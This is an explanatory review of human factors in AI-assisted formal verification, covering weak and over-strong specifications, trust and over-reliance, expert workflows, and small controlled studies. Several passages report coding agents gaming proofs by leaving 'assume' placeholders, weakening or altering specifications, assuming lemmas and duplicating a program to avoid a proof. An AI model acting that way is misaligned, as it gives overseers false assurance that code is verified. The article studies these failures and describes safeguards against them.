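# Human factors of AI-assisted formal verification: usability, trust and over-reliance on machine-generated specifications

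## What a verifier checks and what it leaves to people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its *specification* requires. The specification states what the program must do, in a notation precise enough for a machine to analyze. A *program verifier* takes the program and the specification and looks for a proof that the program meets the specification on every possible input. Testing can expose errors on the inputs it tries, but it cannot rule out errors on other inputs.

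For most of its history, verification was slow expert work that engineers reserved for software where mistakes have serious consequences, such as cryptography. Language models now do much of that work, and increasingly they also write the specifications, from code, tests, documentation or a request. The human factors of AI-assisted verification are how the people still involved use the tools, what they take "verified" to mean, and whether they notice when a machine-generated specification describes the wrong program.

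### A specification for a search routine

Linear search is a simple routine that goes through an array, a numbered row of values, looking for a value x. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. According to the English comment above the routine, it should return an index where x occurs, or -1 if there is none. Index positions start at 0, so in the array [3, 2, 1, 3] a search for 2 should return 1 and a search for 0 should return -1. A search for 3 may return either 0 or 3.

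A specification for such a routine has up to two parts. The *precondition* is what must hold before the routine runs. Linear search needs none, since it works on any array. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the stretch it is looking at, needs a sorted array, so Dafny would reject a program that called it on [3, 2, 1, 3]. The *postcondition* is what the routine guarantees when it ends. Faria and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the postcondition for linear search, and in different attempts it combined these clauses differently:

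| Clause | Requirement on the result r, for an array of length n |
|---|---|
| Absence | If r = -1, then x is nowhere in the array |
| Position | If r ≥ 0, then r < n and the value at position r is x |
| Range | r is at least -1 and less than n |
| First occurrence | If r ≥ 0, then x is nowhere before position r |

One attempt had only the absence clause, which deals with failure, and the position clause, which deals with success. Both are conditionals, and a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Consider a routine that ignores its input and always returns -7. The absence clause restricts only a result of -1, and the position clause restricts only results of 0 or more, so neither restricts -7. The routine therefore satisfies this postcondition for every array and every x, and a verifier would be right to accept it. A specification that also accepts behaviour the person does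 not want, as this one does, is a *weak specification*.

The range clause fixes this by limiting results to -1 or a real position, so one of the two conditionals always applies. Adding the first-occurrence clause as well makes the specification *over-strong*, meaning that it forbids behaviour the person would accept. A search for 3 may then return only position 0, so a routine that scanned from the right and returned position 3 would fail verification even though it satisfies the comment.

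| Search in [3, 2, 1, 3] | Absence and position only | With range added | With first occurrence added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 1, or anything below -1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0 | -1, or anything below -1 | -1 | -1 |
| x = 3 | 0, 3, or anything below -1 | 0 or 3 | 0 |

Dafny verified the actual routine, a plain left-to-right loop, against all three versions of the specification. A set of tests exposed the bad versions. Dafny checks a test assertion using only the routine's specification, not its code. Under the weak version, it could not prove that a search for 2 returns 1, because that version also allowed -7. To catch the over-strong version, Faria and colleagues included assertions that *should* fail, such as "a search for 3 returns 0". The first-occurrence clause made that assertion provable, which showed that the specification was too strong.

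The extreme case is a *vacuous specification*, which constrains nothing. A postcondition of just "true" is vacuous, and so is any postcondition whose precondition no input can meet. For example, if linear search required an array of negative length, the routine that returns -7 would verify against all four clauses.

### How the proof gets done

A verifier analyzes one arbitrary pass of the loop, because there are infinitely many arrays and it cannot run the loop on all of them. This requires a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every pass. For linear search, the invariant is that x does not occur before the current position i. It holds at the start because i is 0 and nothing comes before it. On each pass, if x is at position i, the routine returns i, which meets the position and range clauses. Otherwise i increases by one and the invariant still holds. If the loop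 reaches the end of the array without finding x, the invariant covers the whole array, so x is absent and -1 is the right answer.

The same invariant is enough to prove the first-occurrence clause, because if x does not appear before position i, then i is its first position. The over-strong clause therefore describes the code accurately, even though the comment doesn't require it.

Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, are *auto-active verifiers*. People write the specification, the invariants and any hints as annotations in the program text, and an automatic solver searches for the proof. Dafny turns the code and its annotations into a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose truth implies that the code meets its specification (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*). To do this, it translates the program into an intermediate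 language called Boogie, which passes the formulas to a solver, usually Z3 (Ciobâcă and Mercas, 2025, *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny*). The solver often gives up on true formulas, and people then add helper assertions to guide it. More than half of the 110 programs that Faria and colleagues collected needed such help. Even the linear search test contains a line restating that the array holds 3, 2, 1 and 3. Verification can therefore fail on correct code because the solver lacks a hint.

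In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user builds the proof in steps. The postcondition of linear search would become a theorem about all arrays and all values of x, and after each step the assistant would display what remains to be proved. The steps form a complete proof object, which a small core program, the *kernel*, checks. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) liken that object to a cryptographic certificate because the kernel checks it in the same way whether a person, an automated procedure or an AI produced it. According to *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), solver-based tools automate more, but their logic and solvers limit what people can state and prove, while proof assistants allow richer specifications but require far more expertise. The two kinds of tool overlap somewhat. Lean has solver-like automation, and Ciobâcă and Mercas propose an interactive mode for Dafny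 that would display the obligations Z3 could not prove.

### Three questions behind the word "verified"

A verifier checks only whether code meets its specification. It does not settle whether the specification matches the *intent*, meaning what the person wants the program to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Nor does it settle what the proof assumes. People tend to confuse these three questions when they call a program verified. The official Dafny guide qualifies its promise of a proof that code matches its annotations with "assuming they are correct, of course!" The 14 experienced Dafny users whom Mugnier and colleagues interviewed relied on testing and code review to catch errors in specifications, because the verifier does not flag them.

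No algorithm can settle whether a specification matches the user's intent, because a specification is formal, while people express intent informally, in natural language (Lahiri, 2024, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*). To prove that two things agree, a program needs a precise definition of both, and here it has only the specification. A solver could compare the specification with a second formal statement of the intent, but somebody would still have to judge whether that second statement is right. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) concludes that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is correct.

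Course notes from the University of Iowa include a linear search whose contract requires the *first* matching element, so the clause that was too strong for Faria and colleagues is correct in that case. Slides from the University of Porto let any negative result mean "absent", so -7 would be a correct result for any absent value. These are all sensible contracts for nearly the same loop. A verifier can't determine which one is correct, because that depends on what somebody wanted.

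Tests narrow the gap between intent and specification. Each test states part of the intent in a form that a machine can check, and people can judge "a search for 2 returns 1" much more easily than a formula about all positions. But people write the tests and can make mistakes. When Lahiri (2024) checked specifications against an existing set of Dafny problems, one of the tests gave 25 as the cube of 5.

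A specification can also fail to match the intent by leaving something out. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, including the part of the SSH protocol that sets up an encrypted connection. An agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving keys. Every proof still passed and the opening handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. For this component, the proofs covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows, and nobody had specified that the keys must be correct.

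The proof probably assumes more than most users expect. For linear search, the guarantee depends on Dafny's translation into Boogie, on Z3, and on the compiler that turns Dafny into a language such as Java. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full list of assumptions for their proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. They trust the Rust compiler, the two tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's kernel, and their own descriptions of special processor instructions. They also trust that code calling the library respects its preconditions. Their proofs do not cover timing leaks, which they look for by other means.

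The *verification boundary* separates what has been proved from what people must trust without proof. Projects draw it in different places, so two programs called "verified" can offer quite different guarantees. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) concerns a proof about the compiled bytes of xv6, a small operating system. People therefore don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust a formal model of the processor and a Python script that loads those bytes into Rocq. Li and Wang left more to trust for convenience. They replaced many machine numbers with ideal mathematical ones, so their proofs do not cover rounding errors in the original programs.

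### How language models came to write specifications

Lahiri (2026) recounts that in 2021 AI coding tools were mostly autocomplete. They suggested a few lines at a time, and the developer reviewed each suggestion. Much early work on verification asked models for the parts of a proof that a verifier can check, especially loop invariants. This was a safe place to start because if a model proposes a false invariant for linear search, for example, the proof fails and no harm follows.

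Researchers then let models write the specification as well. Lahiri (2024) examined Dafny programs for which GPT-4 had written both the specification and the code. Researchers had kept the pairs that verified, but this filter did not exclude a specification of "true", so they had to review the specifications by hand. By January 2026, Faria and colleagues could give two models ordinary code with comments and tests and obtain annotations that verified for 98.2% of 110 programs within eight attempts. A few of the specifications still differed from the experts' versions. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes the resulting pipeline, in which models generate the specification from a natural-language request, then the code, then the proof.

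AI has since become better at writing proofs very quickly. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, reported in a March 2026 talk (*Lean*) that a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct. In Li and Wang's November 2026 benchmark of 159 human-written specifications, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% and its successor Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%. Ho and colleagues once spent about six months verifying one layer of an algorithm, but they now need only about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review to formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm.

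These gains change where errors can go undetected. Ho and colleagues let agents write proofs without trusting them, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. The kernel doesn't protect against mistakes in the public specifications, so they focused their own review there. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications, which only people can judge.

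### Trust, reliance and calibration

Suppose a model generates the linear search routine with a postcondition for a developer, and Dafny reports success. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, here putting the routine into the product. The two often go together, but a developer with a deadline may rely on output without much trusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out the usual sense of *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, such as the postcondition that permits -7. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, such as throwing away the version with the range clause and starting again by hand. Verification adds a subtler form of over-reliance, in which the developer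 accepts the correct version without reading it, believing that Dafny compared it with the English comment. Nothing goes wrong this time, but the developer overestimates how much has been checked.

Lee and See define *calibration* as the match between trust and what the automation can do. When people judge specifications, researchers can directly measure a version of this, the match between a person's confidence and how often that person is right. A developer who feels 90% sure about each of twenty specifications but is right about only twelve is overconfident. Asking people how much they trust a tool would not reveal this. Raees and Papangelis point to recent evidence that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used novices.

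## How people work with proof tools, and where AI enters

Researchers have mostly observed experts using proof tools, and they did so before AI agents could do much of the work. Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025), in *QED in Context*, watched 30 people work on their own projects for about an hour each and explain what they were doing. Half used Rocq and half used Lean. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded more than 18,000 edits, verifier runs and other events while eight experts solved short programming tasks. Four of them used Verus and four used F\*, another language that relies on a solver. Six of the eight were designers or maintainers of these languages. Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users between September 2024 and March 2025 about whole projects rather than single sessions.

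In all three studies, people work in a loop. They draft a specification, run the tool, read what failed, and add annotations or *lemmas*, which are smaller statements that the main proof can use. Often they also revise the specification.

### One turn of the loop

People drafting a specification need to know what the program is for and how to express that in a form they can prove. Mugnier and colleagues' interviewees pieced this together from documentation, design documents, tests and existing code, none of which was complete. Some wrote the specification first to check that the design made sense, while others first built a working program to win their colleagues' support. Two interviewees began with requirements in plain English, using fixed keywords such as MUST and MAY, and avoided pseudocode. One of them said that choosing a language for pseudocode "starts to shape your idea of what the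 implementation is".

AI can now write the first draft of a specification. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which Claude turns a published algorithm into pseudocode, lists the ambiguities it finds, proposes how to resolve them, and writes the precondition and postcondition.

Experts then run the tool, and they do so constantly. In Jain and colleagues' study, they ran the verifier about 3 times a minute in F\* and 9 times a minute in Verus. The skill is to keep the failures few enough to think about. Experts often use a placeholder such as "assume", "admit" or "sorry" to make the tool accept part of a proof temporarily while they work on the rest. Twelve of Shi and colleagues' 30 participants did this.

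In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent runs this cycle without human involvement, attempting a proof, reading the exact error and trying again. The agent could finish early by leaving placeholders in the proof, so the software around it rejects any proof that still contains one or no longer contains the target lemma.

A failed proof can be hard to interpret. One of Mugnier and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of a Dafny routine that applies a discount by multiplying a price by a percentage. Its postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0. The code meets this postcondition, but the solver needs a hint about the sign of a product, so Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition. Incorrect code could produce a similar message. The specification also has a more serious gap, which Dafny does not report. It sets no upper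 bound, so a routine that returned ten times the price would satisfy it too. Even if the result were capped at the original price, the specification would accept both 20 and 80 for a 20% discount on 100, and the developer can want only one of these.

Proof assistants also produce confusing messages. Eleven of Shi and colleagues' participants complained about one during their hour-long session. One said they spent half their time working out why the tool would not do something "very obvious". AI can take over some of this diagnosis. Wesselink and colleagues' workflow runs a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs to look for cases where a proposed invariant is false. They ran the same check on seven statements whose proofs still failed after every other remedy, and all seven were false.

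If the statement is true, the person has to find the missing annotation or lemma, which requires knowing the libraries and what the solver handles well. Half of Shi and colleagues' participants realised mid-proof that they needed a new lemma. A Verus expert in Jain and colleagues' study spent most of a task on a simple-looking property of subranges, then rephrased the invariant with "for all", and it verified at once. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, was most impressed by AI at this step. Older automation returned an error and left the user to add a lemma in another file, whereas a coding agent often worked out which lemma was missing and added it there.

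While writing a proof, 14 of Shi and colleagues' 30 participants had to change the specification itself. Two of them arrived at the goal "False", which they could not prove, and traced it to mistakes in their own lemma statements. Another spent half an hour rewriting one statement, going back into the proof each time to see how far it got.

Jain and colleagues saw experts change specifications both to fix errors that the proof had exposed and to make the proof easier. Changes of the second kind can be harmless, but a specification that is easier to prove may also guarantee less, so whoever makes the change has to know what the program is supposed to do. An AI agent instructed to finish a proof could take the obvious shortcut of weakening the specification.

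### Three strategies among eight experts

Jain and colleagues also looked for habits associated with success. They grouped 17 sessions, each one person working on one task, by measures such as how often the person ran the verifier and how much of their editing in the first quarter of the session was to the specification.

| | Specification-first planners | Balanced | Rapid verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
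| F\*: sessions completed | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| F\*: median minutes | 21.9 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| F\*: early edits to the specification | 74% | 50% | 46% |
| F\*: verifier runs per minute | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Verus: sessions completed | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Verus: median minutes | 11.8 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Verus: early edits to the specification | 56% | 53% | 44% |
| Verus: verifier runs per minute | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

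The planners did best, but this is weak evidence that planning caused their success. There were only three planner sessions, and in F\* their median time was just two and a half minutes shorter than the rapid verifiers'. The sessions also covered different tasks. Harder F\* tasks came with more verifier runs, so frequent runs may be a result of difficulty rather than a cause of it. In F\*, where specification and proof are hard to separate, the researchers counted all proof-related edits as work on the specification.

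Based on these patterns, they recommended that AI assistants draft the specification early, split the problem into smaller goals, keep the number of open errors low, and interrupt only when the user is stuck in a tight cycle of editing and verifying. They built an F\* agent based on this advice, with OpenAI's o3 as the planner. It solved two of the study's tasks in seven and eight verifier runs, while a baseline solved neither within 30. But the baseline used a different model, o4-mini, so the planning may not explain the difference.

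The planners in this study also wrote their own specifications. Drafting them early made the planners decide what the program should do before they became absorbed in the proof. Someone who receives an early draft from an AI system can skip that thinking, and so may not get the same benefit.

### From suggestions to agents

The first AI tools for proof assistants worked inside the editor. LLMStep (2023) and Lean Copilot (2024), both for Lean, took the current state of a proof and suggested what to do next. The user still built the proof one or a few steps at a time and saw what each suggestion changed.

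That changed in late 2025. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 enabled agents to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs, according to F\*'s own tutorial, *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*. Its examples include a memory manager for OCaml and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections, each with more than 100,000 lines. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove in Rocq that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The agent used a closely related proof as its template. Human experts had spent several months on that proof, and the agent wrote the new 7,800-line proof in four days (Paraskevopoulou, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026).

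Other reports from 2026 describe more of the work left to people. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) covers several kinds of proof work in F\*. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) asked agents to work through a standard algorithms textbook and did not write a line personally. Spiwack instead wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, and left nearly everything else to an agent. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used agents to verify doubly linked lists, in which every item points to both its neighbours.

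| Account | What the agents wrote | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Verified data structures, formal versions of unverified code, and ported proofs | Described problems in English, reviewed specifications, occasionally supplied a key invariant |
| Swamy (March) | More than 100,000 lines of F\* on about 50 algorithms | Criticised specifications and asked for stronger ones |
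| Spiwack (September) | Nearly all the code and all the proofs, in Rocq | Wrote specifications, read the code, watched for tricks |
| Antoneac and colleagues (September) | Specifications and proofs in Verus | Pointed out omissions, judged what remained unproved |
| Wesselink and colleagues (November) | More than 74,000 lines of Dafny on 37 algorithms | Reviewed the pseudocode and contract, changed strategy when the agent got stuck |

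These are experts' reports on their own projects, without control groups, so the time savings are rough estimates. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that three experts did about half a year's manual work in two weeks. Spiwack found that using the agent was much faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but not faster than writing the program without a proof.

### What the experts caught

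Swamy's account of Dijkstra's algorithm shows how much work can go into reviewing one specification. The algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a network. The agent's first version verified, but its postcondition required only that the distance from the starting point to itself be at most 0. A later version required each computed distance to be no more than the true shortest distance. Distances in these networks are never negative, so a routine that returned zero for every distance would have satisfied that too.

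In between, the agent added a loop that checked the computed distances at the end and reported whether they were consistent. Dijkstra's algorithm has no such step, and Swamy suspected that the agent had borrowed it from another algorithm in the same chapter. Several rounds of AI reviewers had missed the extra loop. Swamy gave feedback about a dozen times before the specification required every computed distance to *equal* the true shortest distance. Even then, the specification defined the true distance using another function that the agent had written. The agent proved that no path is shorter than this function's value and that some path achieves it, but a reviewer still had to check the definitions of a path and its length.

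Antoneac and colleagues' main problem was unproved assumptions. Claude's first proof of a linked list contained 75 "assume" statements. Further work reduced the number to 11, but the user had to point out the agent's omissions along the way. Verus reported 45 items verified and no errors with those 11 assumptions still in place.

The researchers then wrote reusable instructions for agents and tried them in six runs, which ended with between 0 and 46 assumptions. Two of the runs used the same model on the same list implementation and left nothing unproved, but one proved a stronger specification, a difference that counting assumptions would not have revealed. The stronger specification fixed the exact order of the list after each operation, while the other fixed only which items were in the list and which came first and last, so it would allow an operation to scramble the middle.

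Spiwack had to guard against an agent that altered specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once duplicated the whole program rather than prove that a revision was correct. Wesselink and colleagues use software to block most such actions. Once a person has approved a contract, the workflow locks it and every definition it depends on, because changing a definition can weaken a contract without altering its text.

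The human role in that workflow shrank over several months. At first the researchers proposed proof techniques and helped redesign failing proofs, but later they mostly monitored progress. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up points in a network, they report choosing the problem and monitoring the work while the agent developed the contract. They acknowledge that a reviewer may miss an error in a contract, which could compromise the entire verification. Their algorithms were well known and probably in the model's training data. I expect review to be harder for a new product feature, which would have no textbook definition to compare the contract with.

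### From writing to reviewing

When agents write the proofs, people mainly review specifications. In Swamy's project, these made up very roughly 5,000 of the 100,000 lines. That leaves far less to review, but the specifications are slow to read because the reviewer has to understand each algorithm, the notation and the supporting definitions. Statements can also change while the agent works, and Spiwack found it very difficult to spot changed lemma statements among many updated proofs.

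F\*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* gives a small example of the new task. An agent has to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. F\* can check the proof automatically, but a person still has to check whether the agent changed any definitions and whether "reverse" is defined correctly. The theorem alone does not show that the definition is correct, since a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies it. One suggested check is to prove that reversing [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 2, 1].

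Reviewers can't ignore the code either, because specifications usually leave out some of what matters. A sorting routine may meet its specification and still be slow, or use a different algorithm from the one its name implies. Spiwack had to read the generated code carefully for this reason, and found it hard to develop an intuition for code written by something else.

Developers also differ in what they focus on during reviews. Mugnier and colleagues distinguish "formal-first" developers, who came to software projects from formal methods, from "engineering-first" developers, who were experienced engineers before they used verification. The formal-first group tended to concentrate on specifications and the engineering-first group on executable code. If engineers who are new to verification keep concentrating on code when agents write everything, they will mostly review what the verifier has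 already checked against the specification and give less attention to the specification itself.

### What people learned from the struggle

Spiwack compares the difficulty of writing a proof by hand to pain, because it shows the writer where a system is badly designed and gives them a reason to fix it. With an agent, bad design still caused problems, but "the pain is missing". Spiwack lost track of the proofs, one of which filled a file of more than 7,000 lines, and could not tell whether a proof was slow because the agent was lost or because the proof was badly organised.

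The same loss probably affects specifications. Suppose the postcondition for linear search wrongly required the result to always be a position in the array. Somebody proving this by hand would get stuck on the case where x is absent and see that the specification had omitted it. Shi and colleagues watched people make such discoveries. One participant began proving a statement with assumptions missing so that the necessary ones would "jump out" along the way.

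Weak specifications, by contrast, make proofs easier. Linear search is easy to verify against the specification that permits -7 as a result, but verification fails later if another routine uses that result as a position and the verifier cannot show that it is one. An F\* expert in Jain and colleagues' study had this problem with a library function for filtering lists, and rewrote the function with a tighter specification. An agent might do the same, but it might instead add an assumption or change the other routine. The person could see the same report of success in each case.

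This is an inference, because none of these studies compared how many specification errors people notice when they write the proofs themselves and when an agent does. Proving by hand doesn't guarantee a good specification either, since experts sometimes simplified specifications to get a proof through. Agents can also pass on some of the information. When Spiwack's agent concluded that it could not prove a statement, it produced counterexamples and explained them well. Spiwack learned a good deal about most of the implementation by writing specifications and responding to failed proofs. In Wesselink and colleagues' workflow, the agent needs explicit approval to change a locked contract, so a person at least finds out that the proof has run into a problem with the specification.

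## What AI assistance changed in controlled studies

Four small studies, the largest with 25 participants, compared work done with and without AI. Students proving programs in Dafny and people formalizing mathematics in Lean did better with AI, but students writing specifications in the B notation and programmers fixing bugs in the Eiffel language did not. All four studies took place between 2023 and mid-2025, when people mostly used chatbots and editor suggestions rather than agents.

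### Where people did better with AI

For *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), Carreira, Silva and colleagues recruited 14 of the 16 students in a master's course on formal methods at the University of Porto. Each student had up to 30 minutes for each of two problems, one about a queue and one about a binary search tree. On one problem, chosen at random, they could ask GPT-4.1 for help in a chat window. They could run Dafny's verifier on both problems but had no other internet access.

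Each problem contained two tasks. In the code-only task, students received a precondition and postcondition and wrote a routine to meet them, such as one that removes the first value from the queue. In the specify-and-code task, they received only a description in English, such as adding every element of a sequence to the tree, and wrote both the specification and the code. The researchers graded each task from 0 to 20, with partial credit for each step.

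| | With GPT-4.1 | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Code-only task, mean grade | 19.52 | 9.90 |
| Specify-and-code task, mean grade | 15.26 | 8.82 |
| Both tasks, mean grade | 17.39 | 9.36 |
| Students who passed | 14 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The overall means differ by 8.03 points. The paper's text gives the gain as 5.04, which is probably an error, because 8.03 is the midpoint of the reported 95% interval (4.59 to 11.47). Either gain is large on a 20-point scale, and only one student did worse with the model.

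However, a high grade did not require a finished proof, since one student scored 19 with a solution that Dafny did not verify. Seven of the 14 got a fully verified solution to the code-only task without much manual work, but only two did so for the specify-and-code task.

In the specify-and-code task, students using GPT-4.1 scored 2.92 points lower on specification than on implementation (95% interval 1.19 to 4.64, after the researchers removed one outlier). Carreira and colleagues suggest this is because most code online has no specifications for a model to learn from. But they counted loop invariants and other proof annotations as specification, so the figure covers more than preconditions and postconditions. They also made this comparison only for work done with the model, so specifications may be harder for these students with or without help.

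*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) studied seven people as they translated six theorems and their proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean between May and August 2025. Three described themselves as beginners in Lean and four as advanced or expert. They did three theorems in a week without AI and the other three in a week when they could use any tools they liked, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and search engines for Lean's library. Lean checked their proofs in both weeks.

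Access to AI tools raised the probability of a correct result by 30 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 50), allowing for differences between people and between problems. The study was too small to tell whether AI saved time. The best estimate was that people took about 7 minutes longer with the tools, but the interval runs from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. Nobody solved the geometry problem, with or without the tools. Much of its difficulty lay in proving that a certain point exists, which a mathematician would consider obvious.

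A theorem statement in Lean plays the role of a specification, so the scoring matters here. Collins and colleagues counted a result as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right, and one grader marked each problem. One problem asked for every whole number x such that 12x leaves the same remainder as 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2, such as 2, 7 and 12. One participant stated and proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. The proof was valid, but the grader marked the result incorrect because the theorem gave only half the answer. The statement is a weak specification in the sense used earlier, because it would also be true of an equation whose only solution was 2.

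A correct statement with an unfinished proof also scored zero, so the gain of 0.30 doesn't show whether AI helped people state theorems, prove them, or both.

Faria and colleagues also found higher success rates with an AI tool for Dafny, in a study of seven students.

### Where they did not

In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT helped final-year undergraduates at the University of Luxembourg write specifications in the B-method. A B-method specification describes an *abstract machine*, which has variables for a system's state, operations that change the state, and invariants that every state must satisfy. For example, one student's prompts describe a food truck, with a menu and an operation for recording a sale. Six students took part in May 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5,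 and ten in May 2024, when it used GPT-4.

The students first had up to two hours to turn an English description into a B specification without AI. Later they did a similar exercise with ChatGPT. Two instructors marked the results, giving the most weight to whether the operations met the requirements.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, average mark | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| 2024, average mark | 73.3% | 70.9% |

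These figures give no sign that ChatGPT helped, but they don't show that it did harm, because no control group did the second exercise without it. The second exercise may have been harder, or the students may have been less motivated than in the first, which counted for 30% of the course mark. The researchers also asked students to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as possible, while putting correctness first, which may have led some to keep text they would otherwise have dropped.

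Students had a checker, Atelier B, for both exercises, and some pasted its error messages into ChatGPT. The exercises involved only a specification, with no code to verify. A checker can find syntax errors in a B specification, or an operation that breaks an invariant. But a specification in which recording a sale failed to reduce the food truck's stock, for example, could still pass both checks.

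Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, supplied the specifications instead. They gave volunteers who knew at least basic Eiffel two hours to fix nine faulty programs. Eiffel lets programmers write preconditions and postconditions in the code, and the auto-active verifier AutoProof checks the code against them. They randomly assigned participants to work with GPT-4o mini or without AI. Four people from the AI group did not turn up, which left 10 with the model and 15 without.

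The AI group solved fewer tasks. Its lowest, median and highest scores were all below the other group's, and it submitted more incorrect fixes. Nobody in the AI group solved the hardest task, a binary search for the first occurrence of a value. Huang and colleagues ran no detailed statistical analysis because the groups were so small, and chance could have put stronger programmers in the group without AI.

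Inexperienced programmers solved more tasks with GPT-4o mini than without it, while experienced programmers solved somewhat fewer. People with long experience of Eiffel in particular did seem to benefit, perhaps because they could quickly recognise bad suggestions, but each of these groups had few participants.

One of the nine bugs was in a specification. A routine for setting a clock had a precondition that allowed the hour to be 24, while the rest of the program required hours below 24. AutoProof could expose this error because two parts of the specification disagreed, but it would not have detected the error if both had allowed 24.

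### How people used the help

Most participants had a verifier and a model that were not connected, so they copied messages between them. In Carreira and colleagues' study, 12 of the 14 students pasted Dafny's error messages into the chat. The researchers also compared how the students with the highest and lowest grades had worked with GPT-4.1.

| Number of students who | Top five | Middle four | Bottom five |
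|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about one task at a time | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Told the model which approach to take | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only prompted, without editing the code | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The six students who only prompted tended to do worse, but editing may be a sign of skill rather than a cause of success. Telling the model what to do could also backfire. One student kept asking it to use lemmas after it got stuck, and its answers became increasingly convoluted. Another asked the narrower question of which variable could replace the one causing the trouble, then made the change by hand.

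Luck also played a part. One student pasted in the whole file with the instruction "solve this" and got correct answers to both tasks. A second student sent a similar prompt and also received a correct answer, but did not recognise it and told the model to revise it. Carreira and colleagues could not explain why. That student still finished among the top five, but the episode shows that people may reject a correct answer even when they have a verifier.

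Huang and colleagues recorded their participants' screens and identified several unproductive habits. The most damaging was the *hallucination loop*, in which the model gave plausible but wrong advice and the person kept following it. People also struggled when the model listed a correct fix among irrelevant ones. On the hardest task, one participant tried the suggested fixes one by one, with no indication of which were more likely to work, and gave up before reaching the right one. Others submitted small variations on a failed fix without clear reasoning. Some began with a wrong guess, such as that the specification contained the bug, and steered the model towards it.

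Inexperienced programmers sent an average of 25 prompts each, compared with 4.9 for experienced programmers. The most successful users gave the model both the code and the verifier's output, then judged its suggestions and adapted them. Huang and colleagues recommend this approach. They also advise asking the model to list only its changes from the previous version, so that the user can review each one.

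Of the seven participants in Collins and colleagues' study, five wrote most of the formalization themselves and used AI for light autocompletion or to find lemmas. One gave most of the work to AI. In one five-minute stretch, this participant repeatedly told Copilot to "finish this" and accepted seven of eight responses outright. The resulting proof was correct, but it took about three times the average time for that problem, and the participant solved none of the other five problems.

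The seventh participant used nine AI tools during the study, switching between them for different parts of a proof. On the same problem, this person had one tool generate a complete proof, then deleted most of the work and wrote a much simpler proof largely unaided. A participant can therefore use AI heavily during a session and keep little of its output.

Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 people with formalization experience in October and November 2025. Of the 27 who described how they would like to work, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization. Two thirds wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and another 15% never wanted to use AI. Among respondents who used AI sometimes or always, 73% complained that it was unreliable. The researchers recruited mostly through mailing lists and the social network X, so these percentages may not represent Lean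 users in general.

### Trust and performance

Carreira and colleagues' students were evenly split, with seven trusting GPT-4.1's answers and seven distrusting them. Of those who trusted it, three said it produced accurate code, and two said they could check its suggestions with Dafny. One said it helped with key concepts, and another felt they knew too little Dafny to have a choice. Of those who distrusted it, four mentioned syntax errors and two said it was overconfident when wrong.

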